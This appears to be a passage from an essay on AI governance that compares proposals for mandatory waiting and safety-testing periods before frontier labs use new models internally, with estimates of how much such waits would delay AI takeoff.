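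*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives similar estimates. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every small improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

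If takeoff would otherwise have lasted a year, a delay of 126 days would extend it to about sixteen months. That is a useful gain, but in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei hoped that slowing down might add a year or two. Anthropic has so far adopted only a 14-day wait, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Even if takeoff involved six more generations of models and research stopped completely during each wait, the total delay would be only 84 days.

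They also disagree about what the time is for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore wants a pause followed by an international agreement. The waiting period might help under either plan, but on Lifland's view it can't replace the pause and the agreement.

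A capability trigger also needs a reliable measure of capability. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes comparing each model with the last one that completed the required testing, which would stop a company from avoiding the rule through a series of small improvements. The company would register each version with an auditor, then test it for a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything else. The testing period might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

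This version covers more than Amodei's, which restricts only the use of a new model to improve later ones. The difference would matter if Steven Byrnes is right that a new kind of AI could become superintelligent with little help from AI researchers, human or artificial. But annawang's rule would let a company keep training a model during the wait, partly because stopping would create an overhang of better algorithms. If a model could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within a week during a single training run, as Byrnes thinks possible, the company would have to test it during training and be ready to stop.
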